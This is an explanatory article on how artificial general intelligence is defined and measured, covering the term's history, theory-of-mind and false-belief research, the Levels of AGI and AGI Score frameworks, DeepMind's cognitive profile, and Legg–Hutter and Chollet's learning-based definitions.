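# Artificial general intelligence: what it means, whether it needs theory of mind, and how near it is

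## What artificial general intelligence and theory of mind are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence that can do any intellectual task a person can. Many of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. The science journalist Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or soon would. Other researchers disagreed, partly about what the machines can do and partly about what “AGI” means. Theory of mind is a term from psychology for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. It is relevant to AGI because so much human thinking is about other people. Anyone who teaches, bargains or tells a joke has to work out what somebody else believes. Researchers have not settled whether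 a machine without that ability could count as generally intelligent.

Each word of the common definition is open to interpretation. One test for AGI is making a pot of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, an idea often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* This is only partly an *intellectual* task, since guessing which cupboard holds the filters takes thought, while lifting the kettle takes an arm. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, leaves physical tasks out of the requirement, so a system with no arms could still qualify. The *task* could be just making the coffee, or it could include learning to use an unfamiliar machine. *Any*, read strictly, would disqualify a system that failed with one espresso machine but could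 do everything else. Many writers therefore prefer "most", but then somebody has to choose the list of tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the person making the claim can widen or narrow that list afterwards. *A person* might mean a barista or somebody who has never made coffee, and *can* might mean once in a demonstration or every morning without supervision.

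### Where the term comes from

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". The term dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud observed that a fully automated war machine would not get tired or refuse to fight, as people sometimes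 do.

AI researchers arrived at the same phrase without knowing of that paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on programs with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. The editors had also considered "strong AI", but they disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the builders of a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether computers really have minds.

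The book appeared as *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007). Its preface describes systems with some self-understanding and control over themselves that can solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further, describing a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions", none of which Gubrud had required. Legg's description, as Morris and colleagues give it, was simpler. He described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Today's common definition developed from this one, which leaves out both the factories in Gubrud's definition and the inner life in the opening chapter's. Goertzel's usage also changed. In a later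 volume, Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* describes AGI roughly as work on intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas.

Goertzel has doubts about every word in "artificial general intelligence", including "general", since any real system will be better at some problems than at others. Pennachin and Goertzel call even human intelligence "not all that general", because so much of it serves situations that recurred during human evolution, such as seeing, moving and dealing with one another. They note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. If they are right, a machine that matches people "in general" matches a rather particular set of strengths, and one of the largest is skill at dealing with other minds.

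### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. The distinction concerns the range of a system's abilities, not their strength. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, were general although, in Musser's phrase, "barely articulate". A user could ask them for a poem, a translation or legal advice and get an attempt at each, often a poor one.

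Morris and colleagues turn this into two measures. *Performance* is how well a system does a given task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Their levels run from "emerging", which is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, to "superhuman", and each level is divided into narrow and general AI. They classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI", the lowest general level, because it was competent at short essays and simple code but had not got past the emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics. They don't count calculator software as AI at all, so the calculator illustrates the difference between the two measures better than it illustrates narrow AI.

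Two columns are a coarse way to record breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), instead grade generality in five steps, by the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their scale as a correction to the all-or-nothing treatment in Morris and colleagues. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many other proposals, including one that defines generality by how the tasks a system can solve are distributed, and capability by how difficult a task it can manage on average.

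The Legg–Hutter score, which Legg devised with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, combines the two into a single number. It is a system's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate it in practice, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it as a loose guide. It supports their view that intelligence is a continuum on which AGI is a range with no sharp boundary. The score is less useful in everyday argument because it doesn't show whether a system improved by doing new things or by doing the old ones better.

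Superintelligence is a level beyond AGI. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Because this definition requires breadth, Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although both surpass people at those tasks. They use "AGI" for roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by their standard, should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because otherwise the experts might build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

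In conversation, people often confuse AGI with superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, while others mean something like consciousness. The terms also overlap because current models already surpass people at many tasks. As Genewein and colleagues observe, the first system to reach the human median on every task will therefore be far above it on many.

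### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" to ask whether the chimpanzee has one. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe beliefs or intentions directly, so an individual must infer them, and it then uses them to predict behavior.

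Premack and Woodruff showed an adult chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a human actor in difficulty, such as being unable to escape from a locked cage or shivering beside a faulty heater. After each tape, they showed her several photographs, one of which contained a solution, such as a key for the cage or a lit wick for the heater. Sarah consistently chose the correct photograph. Premack and Woodruff argued that her choices could be explained by assuming that she saw the actor as having a problem, understood the actor's purpose and picked what would serve it.

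A sceptic can reply that Sarah only needed to know that keys go with locks, not what was in the actor's mind. Tests that ask a subject to predict behaviour have a similar weakness whenever the person in the scene has a true belief. Suppose a chimpanzee and a keeper both know that a banana is in a box. The chimpanzee can predict that the keeper will go to the box simply by knowing where the banana is. Philosophers who responded to the 1978 paper, including Daniel Dennett, saw that a *false* belief removes this shortcut. If the keeper wrongly thinks the banana is in the basket, he will go there instead, and only a subject who keeps track of his belief will predict that correctly.

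Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner made this into an experiment for children in 1983. In their story, as *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* retells it, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it while he is away. The child has to say where Maxi will look. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith produced the best-known version in 1985, with two dolls:

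1. Sally has a basket, and Anne has a box.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk.
3. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to the box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from their own knowledge will say the box. Experimenters commonly add two control questions, as in the study *Shall I Trust You?*, asking where the object was at first and where it really is. A child who gets either wrong probably hasn't followed the story, so their answer about Sally is poor evidence for or against theory of mind. In another version, which doesn't involve moving an object, the experimenter shows the child that a sweet packet contains a key and asks what someone who has never looked inside would expect to find.

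Children typically pass these tasks at 4 to 4½ years, according to *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, but the age depends heavily on the method. When researchers ask no question and record only a child's spontaneous responses, 15-month-old infants seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. Airenti (2015), in *Theory of mind*, calls this result a puzzle, since three-year-olds still fail the spoken test, and suggests that the two kinds of test pose different problems.

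Research on apes took a similar turn. Call and Tomasello (2008), writing thirty years after the research on Sarah, concluded that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, describes how great apes later passed a test designed for infants, which records where the subject looks in anticipation. Call and Tomasello were both on the team that ran it. An ape may look at the right spot for some simpler reason, and *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* partly addresses this concern. An experimenter tugged at a box that he wrongly believed held his object, and the apes tended to choose the other box, where the object really was. When the experimenter had no belief about where the object was, they chose at random. This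 difference counts against the idea that the apes were following a rule about ignorance, though choosing a box is still some way from the spoken reasoning that a four-year-old can give.

Beliefs can also be about beliefs. In an example from *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Ayla moves Murat's chocolate from a drawer to a toy box. Murat passes the window and sees her do it, but Ayla does not notice him, so she thinks he will look in the drawer. Psychologists call her mistaken belief about Murat's belief a second-order false belief. A child who considers only where the chocolate is, or only where Murat believes it is, will wrongly answer "the toy box" when asked where Ayla thinks he will look. Children can usually answer such questions correctly at about seven, according to *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech*.

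### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Arguments about AGI today are mostly about language models. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word in a passage. Doing this well takes a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, which is why one program can answer questions on many subjects and write code. An agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. That other software, called the harness, also gives the model memory and tools.

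It is unsettled whether intelligence should be credited to the model or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since companies often do not disclose how their products work internally and a model tested alone is a poor guide to how the product will perform. They admit that, awkwardly, the same model then becomes "more intelligent" in a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator, which psychological tests usually do not allow.

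A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes them. If the questions have leaked into a system's training text, a high score may reflect memory, so Burnell and colleagues want the test items kept private. Comparing a system with people also requires a human baseline, which is the scores of a stated group on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. The choice of group could decide the result of a programming test. Most adults cannot program, so a system that writes one short working script might beat the median of the representative sample and still fall well below the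 median programmer.

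## AGI as matching the full range of human thinking

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so one way to define AGI is to list what human minds can do and require a machine to match it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach partly because the usual standard keeps moving. Once a program can do something that seemed to need a human mind, such as mathematics or art, people stop counting it toward AGI. Psychologists have spent more than a century mapping human abilities to test people, and they did most of that work before anyone could have chosen the test items to favor or disadvantage a language model.

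Their map also includes abilities that exams leave out because nearly everyone has them. An AI company may advertise its model's score in a mathematics olympiad, but it has less reason to mention whether the model remembers what a user told it last week. A person who could not remember such things would struggle in almost any job. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 2025 models passed only about half of their tests, many of which are easy for people, even though the models did well on much harder benchmarks.

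All this assumes that a map of human abilities also suits machines, which is the most doubtful part of the case.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on quite different ones. Someone who is good at vocabulary questions, for example, is usually better than average at number puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single underlying factor, general intelligence or *g*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

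Later psychologists found smaller clusters beneath *g* using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many tests. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three of these researchers, arranges the results in three layers. *g* is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and visual processing are in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction or remembering which face goes with which name are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in a list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew and more than 80 narrow ones in the whole theory.

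Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, call this the most empirically validated model of human cognition. Since around 2000, the makers of almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person have drawn on it, so it comes with many ready-made tests.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues also compare machines with people, but they started by reviewing nine definitions of AGI from other researchers, from which they drew six principles. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. It should measure both generality and performance. It should leave out physical tasks but include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It should count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it, test things that people value in real life, and set out stages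 of progress instead of a single endpoint.

The stages compare a system by percentile with people who have the relevant skill. A system at the 90th percentile, for example, does a task better than about 90 in 100 of them.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
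| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high percentage, though probably not 100, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. But they do not fix a number or propose a set of tasks, so two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether a system is Competent. Showing that it is *not* is easier, because a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

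A system's percentile also depends on who uses it. Dall-E 2 drew better pictures than most people can, which made it Expert in principle. But many users could not write prompts that got its best work, so Morris and colleagues suggest it may have been only Competent in practice.

The levels are most useful for clarifying what people mean when they argue about AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that language models already were AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that definition at the Emerging level. They place OpenAI's charter definition, which requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, nearer to Virtuoso. Many other definitions, including Legg's, are closest to Competent AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what a system can do but have different levels in mind. Todd notes in *Do we already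 have AGI?* that even in its 2025 update, Google DeepMind still placed current systems at Emerging, not Competent.

### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues supply the list of tasks that Morris and colleagues left open. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill at each one. They derive ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, leaving out physical abilities such as touch and movement. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

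| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
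| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total is the unweighted sum of the domain marks, which for GPT-5 is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Each domain's mark is itself a sum of marks for narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction (2), planning (1) and theory of mind (2), but 2 out of 4 for induction and 0 out of 1 for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the subject sorts cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each choice was right. In memory retrieval, both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none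 of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 28 of the 70 for everything else. Users make up for a model's inability to store new memories by pasting whole documents into each conversation, and developers make up for its unreliable recall by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they can hide a model's weaknesses behind its strengths, which creates a brittle illusion of generality. Pasting in documents, for example, gets expensive and does not scale to a task that needs weeks of accumulated context.

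A score such as 57% is less exact than it looks. People grade the AI by hand against descriptions of tasks, with no fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals. They prefer this to a fixed benchmark, which a company could train its model to pass, and they advise graders to rephrase questions to catch memorised answers. Their "well-educated adult" is also idealised, because a score of 100% means mastering every tested ability, which a college degree doesn't guarantee.

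The scores are also old for this field. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, though newer models had far surpassed both. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract puzzle tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 at 98.5%, 95.0% and 99.95% in September 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues count such puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, so GPT-5's score of 7 in that domain is probably a poor guide to current models.

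Even so, full marks for reasoning would add only 3 points to GPT-5's total, and better mathematics would add none, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for it. The other 40 missing points were nearly all in memory, vision, hearing and speed. The AGI Score of a 2026 model therefore depends mainly on abilities that the best-known benchmarks do not test, so nobody can infer it from progress on them.

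### Equal weights and weak links

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth, but say other weightings could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score about 68 if knowledge, literacy and mathematics together made up half of the total instead of three tenths, and about 51 if memory storage made up a fifth and the other nine domains shared the rest.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because the score depends on how one divides the mind into domains. McGrew's list, as reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model*, treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as two domains, together worth 20 points. If those two were merged, leaving nine equally weighted domains, GPT-5's score would have been 61.

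The choice of weights affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not what it must achieve to qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, and as long as every domain counts for something, only a system with full marks in all ten can reach that score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the domains at all. A sum lets brilliance in one domain make up for complete failure in another, whereas human abilities depend on one another. Somebody who cannot retain anything new will have trouble learning or carrying out a long plan, however good their reasoning. Fourati therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For ten domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the formula is

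((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At *p* = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, so low scores pull it down more. At *p* = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further still. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the score of the weakest domain.

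That last rule would give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, 0, because both got nothing for memory storage. It would also conceal all the progress between them, since GPT-5 gained 30 points across seven other domains. Fourati thinks the rule too severe to be practical and instead averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the published row adds up to.)

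The score of 24 depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, but Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using a thousandth instead would have doubled that mean. Fourati also points out that the new scores resemble results on hard reasoning benchmarks, with GPT-5 getting about 10–18% on one and GPT-4 about 6% on another. Two near matches are weak evidence, especially since GPT-5's low score comes mostly from its poor memory and those benchmarks test reasoning.

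Fourati's general point still holds despite these problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede it. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst parts. They write that their total score "could be misleading", because a system that scored 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. An average is reasonable for tracking improvement from one model to the next, but the weakest domain matters more for deciding whether a system is AGI. The requirement of 100% already reflects that.

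### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in March 2026, divide thinking into ten faculties but don't combine them into a total score, so they don't have to decide how much weight each should get. They base the list on psychological tests, brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues put theory of mind under social cognition, while Hendrycks and colleagues put it under reasoning and give it 2 points in 100.

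The two lists differ in other ways too, so psychologists evidently have no single agreed list for AI researchers to use. Speed is worth 10 points in the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately, since a system's speed depends partly on its hardware and network. They also treat attention and metacognition as faculties in their own right, while neither is among the ten domains of the AGI Score.

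Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier benchmarks for AGI lack robust comparisons with people. Their own procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should be private and vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
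3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentages. Each has a margin of uncertainty because a model can give quite different answers when asked the same question again.

Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would count as AGI, but they describe three hypothetical systems. The first falls below the human median in at least one faculty, so it has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. The second is above the median in all ten faculties and would probably do well in many real settings. The third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten and so matches almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from that. They do say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality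 of human intelligence, so the second profile is the lowest that could qualify.

The second profile is demanding because, although half of all people are above the median in any one faculty, far fewer are above it in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be (one half multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities are correlated, so the true figure must be higher, but a typical adult will still be below the median in a few faculties. A machine with this profile would be more evenly capable than most of the people in the sample. Anyone who thinks an ordinary person is generally intelligent could reasonably set the bar lower.

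DeepMind's approach also treats workarounds differently from Hendrycks and colleagues'. Suppose an AI system keeps notes on every conversation and searches them. Hendrycks and colleagues might well call this a contortion that covers for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, so they accept any kind of memory that keeps track of information as well as people do. But they note that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory, so they want the people in the sample to have the same tools. The disagreement could decide whether some future system counts as AGI, since developers may find it easier to improve a model's notes than to build a model that retains what it learns.

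Burnell and colleagues did not have a profile of a real system to publish in March 2026. They judged that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many of the good benchmarks are public. They said they were working with academics on private tests to fill the gaps.

### Whether abilities cluster in machines

Intelligence tests can be fairly short because human abilities are correlated. From a person's vocabulary test, an examiner also learns something about their general knowledge, and even a little about their reasoning. If a machine's abilities are not correlated in the same way, the examiner learns less from the same test.

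Krakauer examined this by treating language models like people taking a set of tests. He collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Among these, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, far more than *g* explains in people.

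Differences in release date account for part of that figure. Newer models are better at nearly everything, much as ten-year-olds outscore five-year-olds on every test, and a group of mixed ages will always seem to have a strong general factor. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the figure fell to 77%. He also cites a larger study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found 66% across 591 models. On tests of this kind, abilities seem to cluster at least as strongly in machines as in people. Ilić and Gignac still preferred to call what the models have "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign of fluid reasoning.

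The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The general factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to companies specialising after they had all pursued bigger models and more data. But each group had only seven models, so a few unusual ones could produce such a change. Krakauer also looked for a second factor, separating long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall, but his statistical test did not confirm one in any group large enough to check.

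Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between models' abilities in different areas. His evidence is that once he subtracts the factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24. But the subtraction would produce a similar average even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that are still positively correlated, such as competition mathematics with graduate science, are better evidence of specialisation than the negative average.

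These results are consistent with the jagged profiles that Hendrycks and colleagues found. All five core benchmarks are written tests of academic or technical skill, and none covers hearing, speed or the storage of new memories. Correlations also show only whether models that do better on one test do better on another, so they would miss a serious weakness that every model shared, such as a score of zero for memory storage. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. A model's score on one written academic test is therefore some guide to its scores on others, but not to its other abilities, which is a good reason to test every domain separately, as both Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues propose.

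Testing abilities separately does not settle whether each test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the ability it is named after. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that decades of research on people cannot establish this for machines. For example, a person repeating a short list of words has to hold the list in mind, but a language model still has it in its input and can copy it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for written working memory, but it is not obvious that they used anything like the human ability.

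All three groups recognise the problem. Morris and colleagues want researchers to check that psychological tests suit computers before relying on them. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among their main sources of uncertainty and ask for several kinds of task per faculty, so that a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all. Hendrycks and colleagues treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions help more with undeserved passes than with failures, which are easier to interpret. If a model cannot recall yesterday's conversation, its users will notice the limitation however psychologists classify it.

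## AGI as learning new skills as efficiently as people do

Some researchers think intelligence is the ability to learn new skills. A profile of abilities records only what a system can already do. An encyclopedia contains more facts than any ten-year-old knows, but only the ten-year-old can learn a new card game in a few minutes. On this view, a system is AGI if it can learn whatever people can learn, with about as much practice as they need. Skills that its developers gave it through heavy training count for little.

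In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) consider whether a young child, who adapts quickly but cannot do much yet, is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may take only patience, since trying enough possibilities will often work. They conclude that intelligence is learning as fast as the problem allows.

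### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter reviewed dozens of definitions and condensed them into one, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Legg–Hutter score expresses this as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, including a person pushing buttons.
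- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
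- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter compare the chess computer Deep Blue with a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. Deep Blue's *V* for chess is very high, but chess has a tiny weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment. The crude program would lose every game of chess, but it has the higher Υ because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

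Nobody can calculate Υ, because nobody can calculate *K* in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of something, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running whenever one stops to check, and no general method can tell whether they would eventually produce the right output. There are also infinitely many environments, so any real test could only sample them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the answer but never finish. Legg and Hutter do not think this makes it a bad definition. They compare it to randomness, which no finite set of checks can prove. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes certain checks, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern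 that passes them all.

The weights are easier to dispute. They rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that principle as a basis for measuring intelligence. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to each description, but 20 extra bits would make a weight about a million times smaller.

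### Why skill alone is not enough for Chollet

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to the idea of a universal scale. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, which is far more than human evolution required, but cannot survive on Venus or in most of the universe. Human thinking is also general only within limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but not in four. Chollet concludes that a test of general intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that the only sensible range at present is the human one.

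Legg and Hutter's formula also counts only the rewards an agent collects, regardless of whether it learned how to get them or its makers built the knowledge in. Chollet considers this difference crucial, because developers can reach any level of skill they like at a known task by programming in what they know about it or by supplying unlimited training data. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. But when the public got to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned only a reduced version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

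This gives Chollet a reply to the complaint, which Hendrycks and colleagues also make, that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn much else. A chess program can play well without that ability. On Chollet's account, people who were impressed by chess in humans but not in Deep Blue were consistent, because they had always cared about the learning.

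Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Slightly simplified, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)]

*Value* is how much the tester cares about the task, and *skill* is the level the system has to reach. The other three terms compare programs by length, as Kolmogorov complexity does. *Priors* are the share of the shortest good solution that the system contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant information in training that is new to the system when it receives it. If a quick learner absorbs everything in the first ten of a hundred lessons, only those ten count as experience, but all hundred count for a slow learner who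 needs them all. *Difficulty of generalisation* is the share of the solution that can't be derived from the starting system together with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

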